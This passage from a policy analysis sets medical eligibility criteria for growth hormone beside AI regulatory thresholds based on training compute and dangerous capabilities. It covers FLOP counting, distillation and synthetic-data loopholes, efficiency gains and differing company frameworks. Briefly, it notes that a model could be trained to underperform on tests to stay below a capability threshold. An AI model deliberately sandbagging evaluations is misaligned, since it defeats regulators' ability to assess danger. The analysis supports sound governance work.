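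The normal function model is much easier to administer, although it can require more than a diagnosis. The American insurer Aetna's policy, *Growth Hormone (GH) and Growth Hormone Antagonists*, covers children with a deficiency in SHOX, a gene involved in bone growth. A genetic test must confirm the deficiency, and the child's bones must still be able to grow. The child must also either have grown in the past year at a rate more than two standard deviations below average, or be more than two standard deviations below average height and have grown at a rate more than one standard deviation below average. (A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity varies. About 2.3 per cent of people are more than two standard deviations below average height.) A clerk can apply this rule without deciding whether height matters, but someone had to choose the cutoffs first.

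A broader criterion can also cost much more. Colsman and colleagues put the annual cost of growth hormone for a child weighing 30 kg at $15,000 to $20,000. If treatment lasts five years at the lower price, treating the shortest 1.2 per cent of 100,000 children costs $90 million, and treating the shortest 5 per cent costs $375 million. These sums cover only height, and the same reasoning would support claims about other unchosen disadvantages.

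Sabin and Daniels preferred the normal function model. It does well on administration and cost but badly on fairness to Billy. Someone who thinks fairness matters far more than the other two tests could reasonably choose the capability model.

### Normal for whom?

Elselijn Kingma challenged the second premise in *What Is It to Be Healthy?* (2007). Boorse compares people with others of the same sex and age, but the biological facts do not determine this choice. An 80-year-old man with hearing loss typical for his age is healthy compared with other men of 80 but has a defect compared with men of all ages. If people with Down's syndrome were their own reference class, a typical member would count as healthy. Each comparison is factual once somebody has chosen the class, but Kingma argues that the choice brings in the values Boorse meant to exclude.

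Boorse called his reference class a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design. Loi (2013), in *Normal Functioning and Public Reason*, reports three ways Kingma tried to interpret "natural". It could mean common, but some legitimate classes, such as queen bees, are rare. It could mean that the members closely resemble one another, but so do people with certain genetic diseases. Or it could mean designed by evolution, but natural selection also produced sickle-cell anaemia. None of these interpretations picks out exactly Boorse's classes.

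Daniels can accept much of this, since he said in 1981 that some social judgement could enter the concept of disease as long as its core remained intact. Nobody who defends a different reference class thinks that a brain tumour is healthy. This answer works well for most cases, but less well for ageing, mild depression and other conditions whose status depends on the reference class, which are often the ones insurers and patients argue about. Doctors have also got the core wrong. American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, so expert agreement at a given time does not prove that the experts have kept their values out.

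Vaccines raise a different problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) calls the challenge of prevention. A vaccinated child can resist measles in a way that a normal unvaccinated child cannot. If treatment means restoring people to normal, vaccination is an enhancement that society owes no one, a conclusion hardly any doctor accepts. Daniels replies that the purpose of an intervention matters. His *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* counts services meant to prevent disease as treatment, along with those meant to cure it. His own encyclopedia entry adds that equal care after people fall ill cannot make up for unequal chances of falling ill.

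Judging an intervention by its purpose keeps vaccines within what society owes, but it weakens normal functioning as a limit. Herzberg imagines a safe, cheap change to the DNA of an egg and a sperm before they unite that would make the resulting child more resistant than normal to every disease. He calls this an enhancement and reads *From Chance to Choice* as permitting it but not requiring it. Yet it has the same purpose as a vaccine. If purpose is the criterion, society would owe children this change too, and prevention could take them well above normal functioning. Cost and fair priorities, rather than normal functioning, would then have to limit the duty.

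Critics from disability studies, among them Anita Silvers and Adrienne Asch, object to making normal functioning the goal at all. People can live well in many kinds of body, and some technologies give disabled people more opportunities than normal functioning would. The encyclopedia's entry on enhancement asks whether engineers should make powered wheelchairs slow down at the distance where a walker would tire, to deny the user an advantage. Daniels's argument doesn't call for this, because his criterion limits what others must pay for, not what people may have. Where medicine cannot restore a function, he holds that society owes other support to make up for the loss. But he also writes that the ultimate goal of health policy is for everyone to function normally. A deaf woman who regards deafness as part of her culture could accept an interpreter from Daniels's health service and still reject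 its description of her as someone who doesn't function normally.

The criterion can also disappoint people whose talents are unusual. McGee describes a piano tuner who injures his hand. After months of physical therapy, the hand works as well as most hands do, but he can no longer tune pianos. His therapists say he has recovered by ordinary standards and that restoring his old skill would cost millions of dollars. They are right if we compare him with the species, but Daniels's account of opportunity suggests asking what his own talents would have allowed him to do, and by that measure he has lost a large part of his share. Measuring his grip more precisely would not settle which comparison to use.

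### One hormone, two decisions

Doctors diagnose children like Billy with *idiopathic short stature*, which means they are much shorter than average for no known medical reason. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved growth hormone for these children in 2003, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) refused to approve it in 2007. The two manufacturers sold the same compound, and the expected gain in adult height was about the same, roughly 7 cm in the American documents and 6 to 7 cm in the European ones.

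Murano (2020), in *A Disability Bioethics Reading of the FDA and EMA Evaluations*, compared the agencies' reasoning. The FDA based its case on equity. American doctors could already prescribe growth hormone for several conditions in which children do not lack it, including Turner syndrome, a chromosomal disorder in girls. In those conditions the hormone adds height but does not treat other problems, such as ovarian failure. The FDA argued in its briefing document that if a girl with Turner syndrome is treated because she is short, it is unfair to refuse an equally short child who has no diagnosis. It listed disadvantages of being short, from bullying to height requirements for certain jobs, and counted reaching the normal range of height as a benefit in itself.

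The EMA's experts described the children as "normal in terms of health, but abnormal in terms of height". They considered a gain of a few centimetres a modest benefit and saw no proof that the children became happier or better adjusted. They weighed this against possible long-term harms, including tumours and diabetes. Some called the treatment cosmetic. The experts also rejected the analogy with Turner syndrome and wanted separate evidence for each condition.

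The agencies disagreed partly about the evidence. They assessed different companies' applications, and some European experts doubted the gain in height because the study that reported it had no control group. But the FDA also acknowledged that earlier studies had not shown psychological benefits. It approved the drug on height alone, whereas the EMA wanted the added height to lead to some other benefit. More trials could show whether taller children are happier, but regulators would still have to decide whether the drug needs to make them happier.

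The experts within each agency also disagreed. Eight of the FDA's ten advisers favoured approval, although only three were convinced that the gain in height was clinically meaningful. At the EMA, 14 of 24 experts voted against approval. Both agencies answered a narrower question than Daniels's. A regulator decides whether a company may market a drug for a given use, and approval does not oblige an insurer to pay for it.

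Once the FDA stopped relying on a diagnosis, it needed a numerical cutoff. It approved the hormone for children more than 2.25 standard deviations below the average height for their age and sex, the shortest 1.2 per cent. For adult men, this corresponds to 159.8 cm. Doctors apply the rule to a child's current height, but if it applied to adult height, Billy, at a predicted 160 cm, would be two millimetres too tall. The FDA had replaced an apparently arbitrary distinction between Johnny and Billy with another between Billy and a boy very slightly shorter.

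A limit set as a share of the population can also move. Colsman and colleagues point out that if every child below the first percentile grew taller, other children would become the shortest 1 per cent and qualify. Regulators could prevent this by keeping an old growth chart, but doctors would then be treating children for being short by an earlier generation's standard. Use of growth hormone grew in any case, from perhaps 1,000 people a year to tens of thousands, Fost told the Los Angeles Times (2007).

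### Whose idea of urgency?

Billy may want to be tall more than anything else, but the strength of his wish does not settle what other people owe him. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained why in *Preference and Urgency* (1975). A man might gladly go hungry to build a monument to his god, but his claim on others for help with the monument is still weaker than his claim for help in getting enough to eat. Scanlon argued that we judge the urgency of a claim by a standard that does not depend on the tastes of the person who makes it. In *Equity of Access to Health Care*, Daniels similarly observes that some functions of health care are more urgent than others.

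Scanlon considered two accounts of where such a standard comes from. On the first, the standard reflects the fact that some things simply are more important for human beings. On the second, people construct the standard for moral argument, because their preferences differ and they need some basis for justifying decisions to one another. A standard constructed this way can depend on values, but it has to be the best one available that people with different preferences can accept. Normal functioning fits this description better than it fits Boorse's. Kingma shows that someone has to choose the reference class, but this objection is less damaging on the second account, because people who construct a standard together expect to make choices.

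Rawls adds a requirement of *publicity*, which means that citizens in a just society know which principles govern their institutions, accept them, and know that others accept them too. A secret formula for rationing care would fail this requirement even if it always gave the right answer. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he also argued that citizens settling the most basic political questions should rely only on common-sense reasoning and the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial, so that nobody has to accept another person's religion or philosophy to check the result.

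Loi considers Daniels's criterion in terms of this idea of public reason. A hormone test clearly meets Rawls's restriction on evidence. The step from the test to the duty is harder to justify, because science cannot show that a disadvantage matters more when it comes from a tumour than when it comes from short parents. Supporters of the criterion have to defend that priority with political reasons that Billy's parents could accept. They can say that a wider criterion would be impossible to administer or would take money from sicker children. These are respectable reasons for having a usable rule, but they do not depend on any difference between the two boys. Daniels came to think that normal functioning leaves many questions of priority open, and he and Sabin turned to fair procedures to settle them.

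### Four tests for a public criterion

The long argument over normal functioning suggests four questions to ask of any public criterion:

1. Can people who disagree about values use the same methods to find out whether a case meets it?
2. Does it follow the reason for the duty closely enough?
3. Could people with different values accept it as fair, including those who lose by it?
4. Can officials apply it to real cases at a cost that society can bear?

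The first comes from Daniels's appeal to biomedical science and Rawls's restriction on evidence. The case of Johnny and Billy shows why the second is needed, since a criterion can be easy to check and still separate people with the same need. The third comes from Scanlon, and the fourth combines two of the practical tests that Sabin and Daniels proposed. Normal functioning does well on the first and fourth and less well on the other two. Daniels could still defend it, because the capability and welfare models do better on the second but worse on the first and fourth.

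Daniels, Scanlon and Rawls were not writing about AI thresholds in these works, so applying the four tests to such thresholds extends their arguments. For AI, the duty exists because some models could cause great harm. A threshold would do well on the tests if developers and their critics could both check whether a model meets it, it followed the danger closely, a company whose model is just above it and a citizen worried about models just below it could both see it as fair, and a small agency could enforce it.

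This is harder for AI than for medicine because AI models have no species norm. Doctors can compare Johnny's hormone levels with those of millions of other boys, because human biology changes very slowly. But developers keep changing how they build AI models, so a model that is typical one year may be obsolete the next. Even a typical model could be unsafe, because every leading model could acquire the same dangerous ability at once. Medicine could face a similar problem. *You cannot have your normal functioning cake and eat it too* argues that normal functioning would be an inadequate basis for justice in health care if enhancements became widespread.

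Regulators could instead use a human norm and measure how much a model adds to what a person can do without it. They would then have to decide whether that person is a school-leaver, a biology graduate or a professional virologist, which is Kingma's reference class problem again. The choice could change the verdict, because a model that greatly helps the school-leaver may add nothing to what the virologist already knows.

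## Does training compute track what regulators care about?

A regulator who counts training operations does not have to decide whether to assess a model's danger in the hands of a school-leaver or a virologist, because the count is the same whoever uses the model. But operations are harmless in themselves, so a compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous.

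Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended this assumption with a chain of three correlations:

1. Models trained with more compute have a lower *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers call this regular pattern a *scaling law*.
2. Models with a lower loss tend to be better at tasks such as writing code or answering questions about biology.
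3. More capable models tend to be riskier, because criminals can do more with them and because more people rely on them, so failures do more harm.

Heim and Koessler admit none of these correlations is perfect. Larger models do worse on a few tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Imperfect correlations weaken quickly in a chain. Suppose each one is 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and each quantity affects only the next. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody knows the real figures, but Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

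Compute also predicts a model's average performance over many tasks better than its performance on any single one, according to earlier research cited in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. This limits compute's usefulness to regulators, who worry about a few particular abilities, such as designing pathogens, rather than average performance.

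The other arguments for using compute are practical. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, because it has to plan its use of chips in advance. Erben and colleagues think developers would typically know that a model will cross a threshold one to three weeks before its main training run begins, while capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test to stay below a capability threshold, but cutting compute to stay below a compute threshold generally makes the model weaker. Finally, compute is expensive, so companies above a high threshold can usually afford to comply.

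Heim and Koessler add that outsiders could check the total. Cloud companies that rent out chips can see how much a customer uses them without seeing the model or its data. So far this is mostly a possibility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical way to verify them. Erben and colleagues are unsure whether the AI Act gives officials access to cloud companies' records. (Heim is also an author of that study and of Pistillo and colleagues' article, so the three works are not independent support for compute.)

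### Counting the operations

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with one line of arithmetic:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (mainly the weights that the model learns), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

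Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American one. Erben and colleagues give the same figure. They estimate that one later stage, in which Meta trained the model on examples of good answers, added only about 1 per cent.

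The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but a *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct number to put in the formula is 37 billion, because idle parameters do no arithmetic. This gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. Someone who didn't know this and used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

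Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds each chip ran, its peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of an image model whose developer used chips for a total of 200,000 hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second and achieves 50 per cent of that speed, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

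Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The guidelines let developers use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24, just below the European threshold, when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25, just above it.

An error of 30 per cent in estimating training compute matters less than it may seem, because the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and the error corresponds to little more than two months of that growth. Competent people can still disagree about whether a model near the threshold crosses it, but they will not mistake a small model for a very large one.

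### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

European negotiators agreed on the "systemic risk" category in December 2023, drawing on proposals from the European Commission and from Spain, which then held the presidency of the EU Council. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, whether to regulate developers of foundation models at all was among the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the talks.

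The official aim of capturing the most advanced models roughly explains why the threshold was high, but no official account seems to explain why it was 10^25 rather than 5 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's research service, said only that legislators "likely" chose it to capture the leading models of the time. The facts fit that guess. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had reported crossing 10^25, and of estimates that put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others above it.

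The American number, 10^26, has even less explanation, because President Biden's order gave no reason for it. California's bill SB 1047 used the same number in 2024, before the three state laws did. Heim and Koessler found no model officially reported at that level by July 2024 and concluded that Biden's order was aimed at future models. They were also unsure that the order's lower threshold for biological models made sense, because specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general models and depend more on the quality of their data.

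Estimates of what it costs to train a model at 10^25 or 10^26 operations also differ. Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) put the costs at 10 million and 100 million dollars. Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, predicted that the European threshold of 10^25 would catch more companies than its drafters expected. Heim and Koessler estimated 7 million and 70 million dollars, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff costs. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching 10^25 at "tens of millions of Euros".

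The threshold with the best recorded reasons is one of the least demanding. The AI Act's recitals give models with at least a billion parameters as an example of general-purpose models. To convert this into compute, the Commission looked at eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. Their developers had used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission chose 10^23 as typical. It had first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the number because its smallest examples came from academics and non-profit groups who had trained them only for research. People can dispute the choice of one number from a ninefold range, but the Commission's reasoning is on record for them to examine.

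Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's leaders and Microsoft both supported the idea of a compute threshold in May 2023. People who support a threshold can still disagree about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements that would ban training above a certain amount of compute. Four of them specify the amount, which is 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. These limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand, even though all four groups wanted to prevent catastrophe.

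### Which operations belong in the total?

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict a vast amount of text. In *post-training*, developers teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the scaling laws described pre-training compute and that post-training usually added only about 1 per cent more. Developers also repeat post-training so often that, if it counted, they would have to keep recalculating the total.

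Their second reason soon weakened. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, it used roughly 20 per cent of the compute on post-training to improve the model's reasoning. Later that year, in the Joint Research Centre study, Heim and his co-authors proposed counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, at any stage. They admitted they would probably not have anticipated the shift a year earlier.

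The European Commission also counts post-training towards the 10^25 threshold. The AI Act speaks of the "cumulative" compute used to enhance a model before deployment, and the guidelines translate this into a list of conventions:

| Compute spent on | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
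| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Training helper models that score the new model's answers | No |
| Training the separate models that a developer merges into one | Yes, all of them |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

These choices can greatly change the total. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the compute may go into the attempts. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both. The guidelines do not mention this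 case, but their rule on private synthetic data presumably covers the attempts.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated for training. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to have a different model write unpublished practice problems for it. Under the guidelines the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the law presumes the model poses systemic risk. If the company had published the problems first, the total would be 8 × 10^24, although the model would be the same. The Commission excludes published synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Erben and colleagues would leave the practice problems out in both cases, because other developers could reuse them.

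The convention on *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", may leave a bigger gap. A company could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, use it to train a student with 6 × 10^24, and release only the student. The teacher's compute does not count toward the student's total, so the student stays below the threshold even if it has learned most of the teacher's dangerous capabilities. There is still a case for excluding the teacher's compute, because the student is usually weaker and a developer who distills another company's model may not know how much compute went into it.

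Merging models can instead make training compute overstate capability. If a developer trains two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and averages their weights, the result counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues point out that merging does not increase a model's abilities in proportion to the added compute.

The one-third rule for modified models has a similar problem. If post-training took 20 per cent of R1's compute, it used a quarter as much as the training before it. A different company doing the same work on the original model would have stayed below one third of the original compute, so the guidelines would not normally have treated it as the provider of a new model. Yet that work produced one of the best-known reasoning models of its time. The Commission expects modifications above one third to change a model significantly, but it offers no measurements to support that threshold.

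No convention for counting training compute can capture *inference*, the compute spent when people use a model. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better when they work for longer. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 500 tokens and 8 × 10^15 to write 10,000. A user can therefore get a better answer by using twenty times the compute, without changing the model's training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches duties to inference.

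Regulators can publish a convention for each of these cases that everyone can follow. Compute thresholds then have measurement objectivity, but only after someone has decided what to count. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition also gives developers a reason to favour techniques it leaves out.

### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If the amount falls by a factor of r every year, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 / r^t after t years:

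| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the threefold rate, a company could match the original model after three years with less than 4 per cent of the compute. At the sixfold rate, the new model's training compute would fall below even the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

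Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has tried to measure the actual rate of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. The 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 14 months, so over three years the compute needed would fall by a factor of between about 6 and about 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Epoch AI researchers, used a different method and found somewhat faster progress, again with wide uncertainty. Better experiments could narrow the range, but Erben and colleagues consider them prohibitively expensive, and the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

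Even among leading models, a more capable model can use less training compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again, so GPT-5 is a reason for caution about the correlation between compute and capability, but doesn't prove that it has disappeared.

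Efficiency gains seem to be a reason to lower the threshold, but Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European one from 10^25 to 10^26, arguing that it now covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Both recommendations can be right because they serve different aims. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models of the day has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model that can do a particular dangerous thing has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

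Suppose that expert help with making a pathogen first becomes possible in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model trained with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP could offer the same help three years later, and it would fall below both the European and the American thresholds. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of "the most advanced models", which the Commission says does not refer to a fixed level of ability, and this wording favours a rising threshold. But the older model's help would remain just as dangerous after better models appeared, unless society had used the time to prepare vaccines and other defences.

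### A filter before closer testing

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. She pointed out that newer, smaller models often beat older, larger ones. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, which outperformed Falcon 180B, released in 2023. The Llama model took only about a fifth as much compute by the 6 × P × D formula. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it search for information, which adds nothing to its training compute.

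In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, he questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations rather than its actual risks. His veto message warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones.

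A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which leaves out the same small models. The bills' different duties make the two decisions easier to reconcile. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Whatever Newsom's own reasons were, SB 53's duties are lighter, so its compute threshold doesn't have to track risk as closely to justify them.

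Lawyers and economists have made a different complaint. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* warns that compute thresholds may lock in particular technologies and business models. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) names Amazon and Microsoft among the members that supported or contributed to the work.) JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) accepts that developers need a clear line and rejects a test with many qualitative parts, but argues that whatever the law measures should serve the law's purpose.

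Defenders of compute reply that these critics expect too much of it. Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and colleagues, and Transformer all describe the threshold as a first filter. Regulators use compute to choose which models to examine, then use closer tests to decide what the developers must do. Heim and Koessler compare this with American environmental regulators, who first check whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a set level and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

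Using a compute threshold to choose which models to test can save a great deal of testing time. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and testing one properly takes 1,000 hours. Testing them all would take a million hours. If a compute threshold picks out 30 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, the tests take 30,000 hours and regulators miss one dangerous model. The 21 false alarms take up some of their developers' time but do not keep any useful model off the market. Transformer adds that testing every model would hurt start-ups most, because large companies can afford it.

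This answers the complaint that a compute threshold catches harmless models. It does much less to address the complaint that the threshold misses dangerous ones, because models below it never reach the better, second-stage tests. If efficiency gains leave only 5 of the 10 dangerous models above the threshold, even perfect tests will miss the other 5.

Transformer answers that new dangers should appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so regulators who test those models will learn of the dangers before smaller models pose them too. This is a good argument for early warning, although GPT-5 shows that the most capable model is not always the one trained with the most compute. It is a weaker argument for protection, because a warning about one company's large model does not oblige another company to test a small one. The European Commission can respond by designating a smaller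 model as posing systemic risk, but the American states' definition of a frontier model has no such exception.

### Adjusting the count or replacing it

Regulators could keep the filter useful by correcting for efficiency. *Effective compute* is the compute a developer would have needed to train the same model with methods from an earlier date. If methods have become 27 times as efficient since 2024, a model trained with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP has an effective compute of about 10^25 FLOP in 2024 terms and would cross the European threshold. Heim and Koessler think this would track risk better than the plain count, but it is much harder to measure. Regulators would have to choose an efficiency factor from Epoch AI's wide range, and a developer with unusually good methods would have to reveal them for the correction to be accurate.

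Regulators could instead measure ability directly. A separate study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a few numbers that represent a model's general capability. A model with high enough scores would then count as advanced, however little compute it took to train. But a model can't be tested until it exists, so regulators would lose the early notice they get from using compute.

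Work from 2026 mostly keeps compute as a regulatory measure but gives it a smaller role. *Beyond Training* treats compute thresholds as a useful way to identify powerful models during training, but not as a way to govern what happens to them afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more skeptical, questioning whether regulators can reliably measure compute and whether the thresholds separate risky models from safer ones and will continue to do so.

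These doubts matter more for some of the four tests drawn from health care than for others. Compute still does well on shared methods, because a developer and its fiercest critic can use the same formula and, once they know the inputs and conventions, get nearly the same answer whatever they think about the danger. It also does well on cost, because a small agency can check a calculation far more easily than it can run a laboratory. It does less well on acceptance. A company just above 10^25 can reasonably ask why the line is there, and the official record offers little explanation beyond a wish to capture the leading models of 2023.

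The main weakness of training compute as a threshold is its loose link to danger, which is the reason for imposing duties on developers. When developers improved their models mostly by making pre-training larger, compute was a fair guide to which models might be dangerous. It has become a poorer guide as developers have relied more on better methods, distillation, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning during use. Regulators can fix a bad rule for counting operations by publishing a better one, but a more exact count will not make compute a good guide to danger again.

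## Can different evaluators agree that a model has a dangerous capability?

A capability threshold can catch a dangerous model even if its developer used little compute, but testing for a capability is much harder than measuring compute. Two laboratories can test the same model for a dangerous ability and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, because they set different tasks, compared the model with different alternatives or gave it different amounts of time.

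### The parts of a capability threshold

Suppose a law regulates any model that crosses the following threshold. Evaluators give the model standard hacking tools and a budget of 100 million tokens, and ask computer science graduates to use it to take over a particular simulated company network within a week. The model crosses the threshold if at least 20 per cent of them succeed, compared with only 10 per cent using a search engine. Evaluators can disagree about whether a model crosses the threshold if the law doesn't specify each of these details.

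| Part | In the example | How evaluators could differ if the law left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Taking over a particular simulated network in a week | One builds a badly protected network, another a well-protected one |
| Actor | Computer science graduates | One recruits school-leavers, another professional hackers |
| Baseline | A search engine, with which 10 per cent succeed | One compares the model with a search engine, another with last year's AI models |
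| Uplift (the improvement over the baseline) | The rise in the success rate | One counts successes, another counts hours saved |
| Elicitation (the effort to bring out what the model can do) | Standard tools and 100 million tokens | One allows a tenth of the tokens |
| Pass mark | 20 per cent, or twice the baseline | One is satisfied with 12 per cent, another wants 50 |

Some thresholds concern what a model can do by itself. These are much cheaper to test because evaluators don't need to choose an actor or a baseline, or recruit participants. But a model that cannot finish an attack alone may still help a person a great deal in carrying one out.

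Developers have chosen very different baselines. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a novice who uses the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. Amazon's cyber threshold, listed in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), uses other publicly available research or tools, which may by now include rival AI models.

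Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a group has a 4 per cent chance of completing a harmful task without generative AI, 5 per cent with the best models of 2023, 10 per cent with today's publicly available models, and 12 per cent with a new model. The new model's uplift is then 3, 2.4 or 1.2 times, depending on the baseline. If the threshold is a doubling, the model crosses it on the first two baselines but not the third.

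A baseline that is updated as the market changes also allows danger to accumulate. If each of four successive models improves the group's chances by a factor of 1.2 over the last, their chances more than double, even though no single model comes near the pass mark. The argument for updating the baseline is that withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can get nearly the same help elsewhere. Google uses the world without generative AI as its baseline when deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability, but considers what rival models offer when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

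### What the companies leave open

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and Google's framework has one. The frameworks use several terms from computer security. A *hardened* system is one that its owners have taken steps to protect, and a *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

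| Part | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google, cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Finding and exploiting zero-days in "many" hardened critical systems, or devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets | "High impact cyber attacks" |
| Actor | Not stated | None, or someone who supplies only a general goal | Not stated |
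| Baseline | Not stated | Not stated | No generative AI |
| Uplift | Bottlenecks disappear | Not needed, since the model acts alone | "Sufficient" for additional expected harm |
| Elicitation | Not stated in the threshold | Tools, for the zero-day part | Not stated in the threshold; "appropriate" tools and computing elsewhere in the framework |
| Pass mark | Not stated | Every severity of flaw, in "many" systems | Harm at "severe scale" |

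Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. In an earlier version, Anthropic described the kind of cyber ability that might pose serious risks but acknowledged that the exact threshold was not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic removed the category in February 2026 without clarifying the threshold. According to Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic does describe tiers of cyber risk in a separate compliance document.

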